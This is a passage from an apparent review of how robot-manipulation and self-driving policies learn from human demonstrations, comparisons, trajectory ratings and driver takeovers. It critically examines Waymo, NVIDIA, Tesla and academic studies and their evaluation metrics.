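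*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that comparisons can still work. Annotators watch two complete attempts, name qualities such as speed or carefulness, and choose the better attempt for each quality. A reward model learns to score each quality separately. The policy then learns from all the attempts with their scores as an extra input, much as RECAP uses its marks, so a user can ask for high scores later. Because the method can reuse old attempts, it needs fewer new ones than PPO, an algorithm common in simulation that Torne and colleagues consider too wasteful for real robots.

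The method did 38 percentage points better on average than methods that used success labels or a single overall preference. The tasks included folding shorts, plating toast and setting a table with a real arm, plus two simulated tasks. This is the most direct evidence here that comparisons can improve a real robot, though the gain on real robots alone may differ from the average. The result also suggests that the usual question, "which is better?", leaves out much of what annotators could say.

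Using a model to judge a robot's attempts saves human time, but the robot still has to make them. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to compare attempts and taught a real two-armed Mobile ALOHA robot three tasks entirely through practice. On benchmark tasks, the method averaged 88.9 per cent success, 23.3 points more than its rivals. Vision-language models often give no preference between clips that look alike, so SPEAR selects pairs with clearer differences. It also starts with a reward that the model generates, which helps the robot find useful behaviour before it learns from comparisons.

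### Practice in simulation

A policy can fail harmlessly in simulation, but the simulator must be realistic enough for what the policy learns to carry over to the real world. Cornelisse and colleagues trained simulated drivers by self-play, with one policy controlling up to 64 road users in nine-second scenes taken from recorded traffic. A driver earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. At first the drivers moved at random and crashed constantly. Training took at least a billion simulated steps, equivalent to more than three years of driving, but only a day on one graphics processor.

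In 10,000 new scenes, the drivers reached their goals 99.8 per cent of the time. On average, 0.44 per cent of the drivers in a scene collided and 0.31 per cent left the road. Leading simulated drivers trained by imitation collide in 5 to 6 per cent of scenes and leave the road in 6 to 12 per cent. The comparison is rough because the measures differ and because the imitation models are trained to reproduce how people drive, not to reach a given point.

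The drivers are still far from safe enough for a road. At 40 kilometres an hour, a car covers 100 metres in nine seconds, so collisions in 0.44 per cent of nine-second drives amount to about one per 23 kilometres. Cornelisse and colleagues cite a human rate of one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco, where driving is harder than in most places. A touch between two simulated cars may not count as a crash on the road, but that is unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference.

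Self-play is an alternative to both demonstrations and comparisons here, because the designers could write the reward in three terms. A reward for driving politely would be harder to write. Some physical tasks are also hard to simulate. Luo and colleagues taught a robot arm to whip a block out of a Jenga tower. They considered the whip's motion too complex to predict, so they trained the arm on the real tower, starting from 30 demonstrations.

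### Comparisons for testing robots

Comparisons can be useful for testing finished policies even where they play little part in training. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities used comparisons to rank seven general-purpose robot policies. An evaluator receives two unidentified policies, arranges a scene and writes an instruction. The robot tries the task with each policy, from starting positions as similar as the evaluator can make them. The evaluator then chooses the better policy, explains why, and scores each attempt from 0 to 100 for progress.

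Atreya and colleagues combined 612 such choices into a ranking with an extended Bradley–Terry model. The standard model gives each policy a single ability score. The extended model also estimates how hard different kinds of task are and which policies are unusually good at them, since two policies may look equal only because a task is too easy or too hard for both. The ranking matched the results of running every policy on every task more closely than conventional testing at a single site did.

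Comparisons need to provide much less information for testing than for training. The 612 comparisons only had to rank seven policies, whereas a reward model has to score every movement a robot might make. The evaluators could also assume that all seven policies were safe to run. However, a ranking doesn't show whether even the best policy is good enough, which is one reason to collect progress scores too. It is also unlikely to reveal rare failures. With the two policies from the earlier calculation, 612 comparisons would have only about a 9 per cent chance of including a single failure.

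## Self-driving systems trained on human driving

Carmakers can collect demonstrations almost for free, because people drive anyway. In the original ALOHA sessions, an operator worked for about three hours to produce one hour of recorded data. A commuter whose car records its camera images and controls produces an hour of data in an hour of driving. Most commuters also have years of practice with a steering wheel and pedals, unlike Palan's participants with their keyboard.

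Tesla's vice president of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, claimed in October 2025 that the company's cars generate 500 years of driving data every day, according to EVBase's *Tesla unveils advanced AI and simulation tools to accelerate full self driving*. That would be about 4.4 million hours a day, or 16 times Generalist's whole collection in 2025. This is Tesla's own figure, reported second-hand, and it doesn't show how much of the data the company trains on.

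Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has paid for much of its human driving data. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo used 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers, and left out all autonomous driving to keep the quality high. At the illustrative $20 an hour used for ALOHA's operators, the wages would come to about $9 million, but each hour of data would cost a third of what it cost with ALOHA.

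A car also records how everyone around it drives. Baniodeh and colleagues trained some models only on the paths of other road users and tested them on the Waymo car. Ten observed miles were as useful for training as two to three miles of the safety drivers' own demonstrations. All of this traffic was recorded while safety drivers were driving the cars through it, so recordings from elsewhere might be less useful.

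### From the road to a trained policy

The process starts with logging human driving. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used images that NVIDIA's cars recorded from three cameras ten times a second, over more than 400,000 kilometres in more than ten countries. The log doesn't have to include the driver's pedal and steering inputs. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), Waymo and Google researchers worked out the steering and acceleration from the car's successive positions.

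Most recorded driving is routine. In NVIDIA's data, drivers were keeping to their lane 91.8 per cent of the time, turning 5.2 per cent and changing lanes 3 per cent. Developers therefore select what to train on. Baniodeh and colleagues removed near-duplicates from a sample of nearly six million drives. Lu and colleagues used a network, trained on about 86,000 scenes that people had labelled, to predict whether Waymo's planning software would crash or nearly crash if it drove through a recorded scene in simulation. They used the network's scores to select the hardest 1 per cent and the hardest 10 per cent of four million scenes. Human judgement thus helped to choose the demonstrations, but through yes-or-no labels rather than preference comparisons.

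The policy then learns to predict where the human driver went next. NVIDIA's model receives the camera images, the car's current speed and acceleration, and an instruction such as "turn left in 50 metres". It predicts 15 positions covering the next three seconds. Naumann and colleagues withheld the car's earlier path because a model can predict well by extending that path and learn little from the images. Waymo's model receives the positions and speeds of all nearby road users over the past five seconds, instead of images. It predicts the movements of eight of them at once over the next 11 seconds, one small step at a time, much as a language model predicts words.

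Finally, the developers test the policy. In an open-loop test, they compare its predictions with recorded drives. A common measure is the average displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted positions $\hat y_t$ and the driver's actual positions $y_t$ over $T$ steps:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t - y_t\rVert$$

The final displacement error is measured only at the last position. In a closed-loop test, the policy controls the car, usually in a simulator, so its mistakes affect the situations it has to handle next.

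### How much more data helps

Naumann and colleagues trained the same model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving and tested it in places it had never seen. Its errors fell along a curve of the form

$$E(x) = \varepsilon_\infty + \beta x^{c}$$

where $x$ is the number of hours and $\varepsilon_\infty$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. They scaled the final displacement error so that it was 1 with 16 hours of data, and found $\varepsilon_\infty = 0.543$, $\beta = 1.358$ and $c = -0.396$. Each doubling of the data therefore removes about 24 per cent of the error above the floor. The average displacement error had a similar slope of −0.417. Lane keeping improved faster with data (−0.413) than lane changes did (−0.348).

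With 8,192 hours, the formula gives an error of 0.58, so even unlimited data would reduce it by less than 7 per cent. Doubling the data from 4,096 hours to 8,192 cut the final error only from 93.6 to 91.2 centimetres. Naumann and colleagues estimate that cutting the error by a further 1 per cent would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 per cent about 29,000 and 5 per cent about 273,000. These estimates may be too low, because the curve fitted to the smaller datasets predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192.

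But the error floor is partly due to the model's size. A version with 31.5 million parameters matched the best error of the 18.4-million-parameter version with only about 3,000 hours of data. Developers who want to benefit from a large fleet's data therefore have to enlarge the model as well.

Baniodeh and colleagues measured how to divide a growing budget between the two. They trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, and found that the best number of parameters $N$ and of training examples $D$ grew with the amount of computation $C$ as

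$$N \propto C^{0.63}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.44}$$

With ten times the computation, a developer should use a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computation, the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models, so driving models need a lot of data for their size. The researchers suspect this is because so much of the data shows cars going straight. Here too, prediction error fell as a power law towards a floor. The researchers suggest that the floor may come from overlapping examples, too little data or the simplified description of the scene, rather than from a real limit on how predictable drivers are.

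### Good predictions, bad driving

Smaller errors on recorded drives don't guarantee better driving. Suppose a policy steers 2 centimetres too far to the right every tenth of a second. On a recorded drive, each prediction starts from where the human driver was, so the error never exceeds 2 centimetres. If the policy is in control and nothing corrects it, the car is 2 metres off course after ten seconds. This compounding error also affects robot arms.

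In NVIDIA's experiment, Naumann and colleagues let their models drive in a realistic simulator, in two motorway scenes with little traffic where the main task was to stay in lane. The average distance before the car left the road increased as the training data grew to 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car would leave the road roughly every 36 seconds. Training on 32 times as much data continued to improve the models' predictions but did not increase the distance further.

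Simulated images differ from real ones, which could have impaired the models' driving. The researchers altered the training images to reduce this difference and also tried larger path-planning networks, but neither change helped. A policy with memory of the last few seconds, or one trained on examples of recovering from mistakes, would probably do better. One kilometre is therefore a poor estimate of what imitation can achieve, but the test is good evidence against choosing a driving policy by its prediction error alone.

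Waymo, by contrast, found that failures fell steadily along with prediction error as its models and datasets grew. Baniodeh and colleagues measured this by briefly training the models to follow a route and letting them drive in simulation for 30 seconds at a time. They suggest that earlier studies found a mismatch between prediction error and failures because those studies compared models with different designs. That doesn't explain NVIDIA's result, because Naumann and colleagues also varied the amount of data while using the same design. Waymo's models had an easier task in one respect, since they received the positions of other road users and didn't have to find them in images.

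The two studies also counted different things. Waymo's models failed if they caused a collision, or if they got much further or much less far along the route than the human driver. A model could therefore fail less often by matching people's pace more closely, without becoming any safer. The researchers caution that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish a law for driving performance.

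Both studies used private data, so outsiders can't easily repeat them. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a public Waymo dataset in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They trained cloned policies on up to about 90,000 nine-second scenes, or 225 hours of traffic. Driving performance in simulation levelled off after roughly 20,000 scenes. Policies trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator collided and left the road much less often, even though they used at most 10,000 scenes. They also made more progress towards their goals once they had trained on 1,000 scenes. But reinforcement learning runs through each scene many times, so it needs far more simulated driving than the combined length of the scenes.

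Jeon and colleagues also tested what the policies had learned about other cars by training simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the future positions of nearby vehicles from a policy's internal activity. Policies trained on more data were better at ignoring distant vehicles, but they still didn't pick out the dangerous ones early enough in near-collisions. Removing random vehicles from a scene made the policies drive worse, though emptier roads should be easier. This suggests they partly relied on irrelevant vehicles as cues.

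When the researchers altered a policy's internal activity to correct a wrong prediction about another car, the planned path they could read from that activity often became safer. Better prediction may therefore lead to better planning. However, this part of the experiment measured the plans inside the network, not how the car then drove.

### Adding a penalty for danger

The best-known argument against relying on imitation comes from Waymo's own researchers. Lu and colleagues argue that cloned policies are never told what makes a situation dangerous. They have to infer it from drivers who rarely get into danger. The researchers therefore combined cloning with reinforcement learning in one objective:

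$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the reward $R$ that the policy earns when driving in simulation, with a factor $\gamma$ below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The second term is ordinary behaviour cloning, weighted by $\lambda$. Both terms guide the policy where demonstrations are plentiful, but in unfamiliar situations the policy depends mainly on the reward.

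The reward covered only two dangers. One part was a penalty for coming within a metre of another vehicle:

$$R_{\text{collision}} = \min(d - 1,\, 0)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between them in metres, so a car that passes 40 centimetres from a parked van loses 0.6 points at each step. The other part was a similar penalty that started one metre inside the edge of the road and reached 2 points at one metre outside it. The system had to learn everything else about good driving, such as stopping at red lights, from the demonstrations.

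Lu and colleagues drew on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. They compared the combination with cloning alone, with reinforcement learning alone and with MGAIL, a method that also imitates people but lets the policy drive in simulation during training. In MGAIL, a second network learns to tell the policy's driving from a person's, and the policy learns to make this harder. All the methods did best when they trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes:

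| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Combination | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

A failure meant colliding or leaving the road within ten seconds. In the hardest scenes, the combination had 38 per cent fewer failures than MGAIL and 55 per cent fewer than plain cloning. The researchers advertise the 38 per cent figure as the improvement over imitation. Across all scenes, MGAIL failed slightly less often than the combination. That difference could be due to chance, because it is about as large as the variation between training runs, and each method had only three runs.

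Cars trained with the combination also drove only 88 per cent as far as the human drivers, and a slower car has fewer chances to hit something. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made the cars drive much farther with little loss of safety, so excessive caution probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

Another flaw in the test put the combination at a disadvantage. The other cars replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react, so a policy that braked earlier than the human driver might be hit from behind by a car that would have stopped in reality. When the researchers examined 40 failures of each method, 15 of the combination's were collisions of this kind, compared with 6 of MGAIL's. MGAIL had 16 small side-on scrapes to the combination's 8, and left the road four times as often.

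Like HIL-SERL's results with robot arms, these results are evidence against cloning alone but not for preference comparisons, because a computer can measure the distance to a van or the edge of the road without people comparing drives. The demonstrations were also essential, since reinforcement learning without them produced cars that swerved, accelerated abruptly and covered only 71 per cent of the distance human drivers did.

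### What the companies say they do

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the company used to rely heavily on high-quality human driving but now has far more mileage from its cars driving autonomously. It says the driving policy learns by reinforcement in simulation, with rewards and penalties for its actions. On the road, a model called the Critic flags poor driving by the company's taxis. Waymo then generates a better way to handle each situation and trains the policy on these generated examples, which serve as demonstrations that no person has to drive.

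The Critic makes some of the judgements that a person would make in a comparison loop. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it checks for safety, obedience to traffic laws, smooth turns and comfortable braking. It covers millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones, far more than people could watch. Waymo has separately collected human ratings of possible trajectories, but in these two accounts it doesn't explain what human judgements, if any, the Critic learned from.

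Waymo also says that replaying recorded traffic is not enough, because the other cars don't respond to what the policy does. Lu and colleagues had this problem with their simulator. Waymo (2026) has since introduced a generative model that produces realistic camera and lidar data for simulated scenes. One example simulation begins with a real encounter with a wrong-way vehicle and continues with generated images.

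Tesla calls its approach "end-to-end", meaning that a single network turns camera images into driving. Elluswamy argues that separate modules for perception, prediction and planning are cumbersome and limiting, according to wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). The term "end-to-end" describes the system's structure and does not specify whether it learns by imitation or reinforcement. Merritt's summary of Elluswamy's talk, posted on social media, lists testing and reinforcement learning among the uses of Tesla's learned simulator. It also lists the difficulty, familiar from Naumann and colleagues' work, that models may do well on recorded data but fail on the road.

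In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president says that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky because even the best models "still hallucinate" and a car can't start over after a mistake. Waymo uses separate software to check each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. This disagreement between competitors is about how to catch errors and doesn't show which of them has the better way to train a driver.

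Other developers also train policies in simulation, but some still use imitation there. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* describes a policy that learns from human driving inside a simulator, without hand-written driving rules. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning in photorealistic reconstructions of real streets. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey from NVIDIA, treats both as ways to expose a policy to the consequences of its actions. According to the survey, simulation takes much more computation for policies that drive from camera images, because the simulator has to render every view.

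Waymo makes the strongest claim about results. In 2025 it reported that over more than 100 million miles without a driver, its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. Even if the company's own analysis is correct, it can't show how much of the safety comes from imitation, since the cars also rely on reinforcement learning, maps, lidar and the checking layer. By August 2026 the total had passed 200 million miles, still short of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show that self-driving cars match the American death rate.

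### Passengers who want a different driver

People may not want to be passengers in a car that drives exactly as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session, they rode through parts of it in simulated autonomous cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that the students wouldn't recognise their own drives.

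On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own ($p = 0.012$). They usually chose the style they believed was theirs (correlation 0.86), but the correlation between that style and their actual driving was only 0.40. Depending on the task, 46 to 67 per cent of them failed to identify their own driving. One student complained that the car left more room than they would have, when it was replaying that student's own drive.

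The evidence is weaker than the $p$-value suggests. The test treated each student's answers on four tasks as separate observations, although answers from the same person are likely to be similar. The simulator also didn't move, so the students couldn't feel the braking, and they could choose only among the styles offered. Their preference for caution was significant on only two of the four tasks. On another, which involved changing lanes behind a slowing car, they preferred on average a slightly more aggressive style than their own.

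A company can answer part of this objection by choosing its demonstrators. Waymo, for example, could ask its safety drivers to leave more room than its passengers do when they drive. But somebody still has to find out how much room passengers want in each situation, and passengers' own driving is a poor guide. Asking them takes longer than asking people about robot clips. In this study, passengers sat through about four minutes of motorway driving to judge each style, while Christiano's contractors needed only a few seconds per answer.

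## Human ratings of driving trajectories

A passenger needs minutes to judge how a car drives, but a trained rater can judge a planned path drawn over camera images much faster. Waymo used this approach for a public test of driving models, described in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The test has 4,021 scenes, each 20 seconds long and filmed by eight cameras. They show rare situations, such as a cyclist losing control, an animal on the road, or a person in uniform directing traffic around roadworks. Such situations make up less than 0.03 per cent of driving.

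Waymo selected scenes with difficult decisions, which raters would hardly ever see in randomly chosen clips. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, software picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent, and people then kept about 30 per cent of that. The dataset has 2,037 scenes for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Waymo has released ratings only for the validation scenes and uses the test ratings to score entries in its competition.

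### How the raters work

A rater first watches the whole scene, then picks the critical moment, when the car has to make an important decision. This is the earliest frame in which the cause is visible and the car has begun to respond. The rater also writes down the reason for the choice.

A prediction model generates up to 64 paths that the car could take over the next five seconds. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and passes a varied selection, usually fewer than 12, to the rater. The rater picks three. One has to be a good response, and the other two should show different behaviour that may be worse.

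Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 each for a safety violation, breaking a traffic law and reacting late, and 1 each for needless braking and inefficient driving. The rater can deduct more if a path has several faults. Waymo treats 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path, and at least one of the three paths has to reach it. The fixed deductions are surprisingly mild, since they leave a path with a single safety violation at 8, the same as one that brakes needlessly and drives inefficiently.

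Waymo's raters get more help than people usually get when judging robot clips. Their software shows a map and the positions of other road users, and raters can step forward in time to compare each path with what those road users did next. But those movements are recorded, so raters have to imagine how a cyclist, for example, would have responded to a different path. Xu and colleagues give no figure for how often raters agreed.

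### From three ratings to a score for any path

A new model's path will usually differ from all three that the rater scored. The Rater Feedback Score therefore measures how close it comes to each of them after 3 seconds and after 5 seconds. If a rated path has a score of $s$, the new path gets

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\,0)}, \qquad m = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\; \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

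Here $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the distances between the two paths along and across the direction of travel, and the two $\tau$ are tolerances. At 11 metres a second or more, the tolerances are 4 metres along and 1 metre across after 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after 5 seconds. They shrink at lower speeds, to half these values below 1.4 metres a second. A path within the tolerances gets the full score, and one at twice the tolerance gets a tenth of it. At each of the two times, the new path is scored against all three rated paths and keeps the highest score. The final score is the average of the two results, with a minimum of 4.

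Suppose a car is travelling behind a cyclist at 6.2 metres a second, halfway between 1.4 and 11, so the tolerances are 75 per cent of their full size. The rater gave 9 to a path that slows down behind the cyclist, and 6 and 3 to two paths that overtake in the next lane. A model's path also stays behind the cyclist but brakes too late. After 3 seconds it is 2 metres ahead of the best path, within the tolerance of 3 metres, so it gets 9. After 5 seconds it is 8.1 metres ahead, which is 1.5 times the tolerance of 5.4 metres, so it gets $9 \times 0.1^{0.5} = 2.85$. The overtaking paths are too far to the side to raise this score. The model's Rater Feedback Score is the average of 9 and 2.85, or 5.9.

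Once raters have scored a few paths, the formula can score any number of new ones, so a developer can train on fresh output from the current policy without collecting more ratings. But the formula uses only distances from the rated paths and doesn't account for the road or the traffic. It also can't distinguish between bad paths. A model that turns right when all three rated paths turn left gets 4, and so does one that exactly follows a path rated 2.

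### What training on the ratings added

The strongest evidence for training on ratings is Poutine, a vision-language model that learned to drive by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with the Rater Feedback Score as the reward. It scored 7.99 on the test scenes, the highest of the six models that Xu and colleagues describe in detail.

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several paths for the same scene and compares their rewards. If path $k$ earns a reward of $r_k$, its advantage is

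$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Four paths that score 9, 7, 7 and 5 have advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. If all four score the minimum of 4, their advantages are all 0 and provide no training signal.

Only the 479 validation scenes have public ratings, so Poutine can have learned from at most 1,437 rated paths. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the model for *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* because its code was not public. Their version scored 7.89, which they say matches Poutine-Base, the version before reinforcement learning. Training on the ratings therefore added about 0.1 points, just over a fifth of the gap between the weakest and strongest of the six models (7.54 and 7.99). The gain is small, but it required few human judgements compared with the amount of driving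 data that companies use for cloning.

AutoVLA, a similar model, was also trained with reinforcement learning, but it was rewarded for staying close to the recorded drive. It scored 7.56, while a third model, HMVLM, scored 7.74 without any reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the ratings made a better reward. The comparison is loose because the models also differed in their training data and in the reasoning they wrote before choosing a path. Poutine also had the advantage of being trained on the score that the competition used to rank it.

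The ratings measure something that closeness to the recorded drive misses. Across 19 competition entries, the two were only weakly related. One entry, WayNet, was among the closest to the recorded drives, but its ratings were well below those of most other entries.

### Demonstrations of an aggressive style

Comparisons seem well suited to teaching driving style, because people may not want a car to drive as they do. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) present TrajHF, a method for giving a driving model a particular style, in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used data from Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker where some of them work, to make a model drive more aggressively.

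The human feedback in training consisted of demonstrations, despite the paper's title. The training set had 3,835 clips of aggressive human driving, and the model's reward was higher the closer its path was to the human's, measured by the average distance between them and the distance at the end. To find clips, the researchers looked at why drivers had taken over from the car. If a driver took over because the car was too conservative, driving style probably mattered in that scene. Software then picked out similar scenes and their key frames, and people checked a random sample.

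Li and colleagues used human comparisons only to test the result. Distance from the recorded path was a poor test of style, because a model can overtake a cyclist more slowly than the human did and still be driving aggressively. Five professional annotators therefore chose which of two paths better fitted the style in each of 199 scenes, without knowing which model had produced which path. On average, they judged the model trained by reinforcement learning at least as good as the original in 75 per cent of scenes, compared with 65 per cent for a model that had simply cloned the same clips.

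These percentages overstate how well both models did because ties count in their favour, so a model that drove exactly like the original would score 100 per cent. The annotators still preferred the original in about 25 per cent of scenes in the first case and 35 per cent in the second, although the researchers had picked scenes where the original's style was clearly wrong. Reinforcement learning did better than plain cloning in these results, but both models learned the style from people who drove that way.

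### A challenge to the ratings

The main evidence against the Rater Feedback Score comes from FluidTest, a rival measure that Sun and colleagues propose in the same paper as their rebuilt Poutine. Five people, three of them researchers on the project, judged the model's paths in 151 of the validation scenes. They compared each path with the one the car had actually taken and said whether the model's path added a threat that the actual path did not, or answered "not sure". In a timing test, answers took an average of five to seven seconds.

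The three researchers agreed on 79 per cent of scenes, with a kappa of 0.71. These two figures fit together if the 79 per cent counts only scenes where all three gave the same answer. When three people choose between yes and no and don't all agree, one of the three possible pairs still matches. Any two researchers would therefore have agreed about 86 per cent of the time:

$$0.793 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.207 \approx 0.862$$

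This is good agreement on a difficult question, though the researchers had first removed scenes with an obviously uncertain future or badly projected paths.

The two people from outside the project were less consistent than the researchers. They had trouble reconstructing the car's motion from a line projected onto camera images, so they found it hard to anticipate danger. Two of the three researchers had also given noisy answers at first but improved after seeing more examples, training the outsiders never got. Sun and colleagues therefore call the outsiders' results a limitation of the study and do not claim that ordinary people can't do the task.

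Sun and colleagues say that annotators needed to see the expert's path to answer consistently. With it, an annotator only has to look for threats the expert avoided, rather than decide whether a path is safe in every respect. The expert's path therefore becomes the standard, even when it is flawed. If the expert passes too close to a cyclist and the model does the same, the model adds no threat by that standard. The expert isn't always a person, since Waymo's recordings include both manual and autonomous driving.

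After human annotators and AI agents had checked and classified the threats, all three models did badly:

| Model | Average distance from expert's path | Any added threat | Added collision threat | Lower driving quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine, rebuilt | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% | 33% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% | 28% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% | 29% |

The model that stayed closest to the expert added threats most often. But FluidTest defines "threat" broadly, with 32 categories that include poor driving quality, and annotators are instructed to count unnecessary manoeuvres. Collision threats were much less common than threats overall.

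When Sun and colleagues divided the paths into ten bands by Rater Feedback Score, 40 per cent of those in the top band still added a threat. In one scene, the expert gave way to a cyclist, but Waymo's raters had given 10 to a path that did not, so a model that drove on also got 10. In another, a model turned towards the edge of the road and got 10 because its path was still close enough to a good one.

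The tolerances make mistakes of the second kind likely. At very low speeds, a path that ends 3 metres farther forward than the rated one still gets the full score, even if those 3 metres take the car into a junction. The cyclist case differs because Waymo's raters had approved of not giving way. They could see what the cyclist did next, while people in FluidTest are asked to consider everything that might plausibly have gone wrong. The two groups may have been applying different standards, and the disagreement doesn't show which was right.

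The 40 per cent figure is also rough, since with 151 scenes in ten equal bands it would be about six scenes out of 15. It is lower than the overall rate for any of the three models, so a high score does seem to indicate fewer threats. The rebuilt Poutine only matches the version before reinforcement learning, so these tests can't show whether training on the ratings made the model safer.

Sun and colleagues are launching a public leaderboard based on FluidTest, so they have an interest in the outcome. One of their arguments for FluidTest depends on an uneven comparison. They say that under a good measure, different models should have difficulty with the same scenes, and report that 73 per cent of the scenes where RAP added a threat were also threats for Poutine, compared with an overlap of 25 per cent for the Rater Feedback Score. But the first figure comes from sets containing roughly half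 of all scenes, and the second from each model's worst tenth. When they compared the worst half by Rater Feedback Score, the overlap was 70 per cent.

### Pairs with and without a clear winner

How hard it is to judge driving also depends on how the paths differ. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares recorded human driving with paths from a computer-generated collection. Its test set has two kinds of pair. In the first, one path stays in the lane and the other makes more progress, for example by moving over slightly to pass a stopped van. In the second, both paths follow the rules equally well, but the human drove more slowly.

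The annotator chose the human's path in 608 of 663 pairs of the first kind (91.7 per cent), but in only 304 of 503 pairs of the second kind (60.4 per cent). Song and colleagues infer that the second question is more ambiguous, which is plausible because whether a driver was careful or merely slow depends on details of the scene. But the percentages measure how often the annotator chose the human's path, and an annotator could be certain of every answer and still choose it only 60 per cent of the time. The only annotator was the paper's main author, who discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. A second annotator would have given a better idea of how difficult the judgments were.

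The results also suggest how well a demonstration predicts people's preferences. Song and colleagues trained a vision-language model to choose between the paths, without telling it which was the human's. The model agreed with the annotator on 76.0 per cent of the pairs. Always choosing the human's path would have matched the annotator's choice on 912 of 1,166 pairs, or 78.2 per cent.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a team that includes some of the same people, found many of the pairs inherently ambiguous. In some, both paths were safe, and the car either crept forward or stood still. The team removed 304 pairs and kept 862. Always choosing the path closer to the human's agrees with the labels on 608 of the remaining pairs (70.53 per cent), exactly 304 fewer than before. Unless some labels also changed, this means the labels favoured that path in every removed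 pair. A neutral search for ambiguous pairs should also have found some where the labels favoured the other path, so the removal is weak evidence about how many of the original pairs were hard to judge.

The same team also asked annotators whether human driving was reasonable in the circumstances, without comparing it with a second path. They said no for 15.3 per cent of 33,577 two-second samples. The team had picked driving that broke a rule or scored poorly on one, so the rate in ordinary driving is probably much lower. But a cloned policy would normally copy these recordings, and a yes-or-no judgement was enough to find the bad ones.

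### Learning from drivers who take over

When a driver takes over from a self-driving car, they both judge the car's driving and demonstrate an alternative, as an operator does when correcting a robot arm. The driver also feels the car move and sees the whole road, whereas someone rating a trajectory drawn as a line on an image has to imagine the motion.

But drivers often take over too late, and sometimes when the car was doing nothing wrong. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, tried to correct for this with 11,162 takeovers from cars in three Chinese cities. A model that imitates the recordings will learn to react as late as the driver did, so they created alternative paths by moving the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and by varying the 32 paths the car's own model had proposed. A second network, the scorer, learned to choose among these alternatives.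 The driving model then learned to imitate the scorer's choice when it was clearly better than the recorded path.

Ren and colleagues avoided the obvious way to train the scorer, using pairs in which the driver's path beats the model's, because the car never drives the model's whole path. It makes a new six-second plan ten times a second and follows only the first part of each one. A plan that looks dangerous might have changed before the danger arrived, so nobody can observe how it would have ended.

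Their method instead lowers the score of the recorded path in the six seconds before a takeover, without saying which alternative should have won. If $s^*$ is the recorded path's score and $\tilde s$ is a kind of average over the alternatives, the loss is

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s^* - \tilde s}\right)$$

The loss is 1.31 when the recorded path scores 2 and the alternatives score 1, and 0.31 when the scores are swapped. A second loss trains the scorer to prefer paths close to the recorded one. It has its full weight only outside those six seconds, so the scorer still learns mainly from demonstrations.

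Ren and colleagues tested the models in 587 simulated scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The original model completed 70.9 per cent of them safely, direct imitation of the takeovers raised this to 75.3 per cent, and their method raised it to 81.6 per cent. In a nearly identical set of scenes, the success rate was 76.3 per cent when they trained the scorer with pairs, compared with 81.4 per cent for their method.

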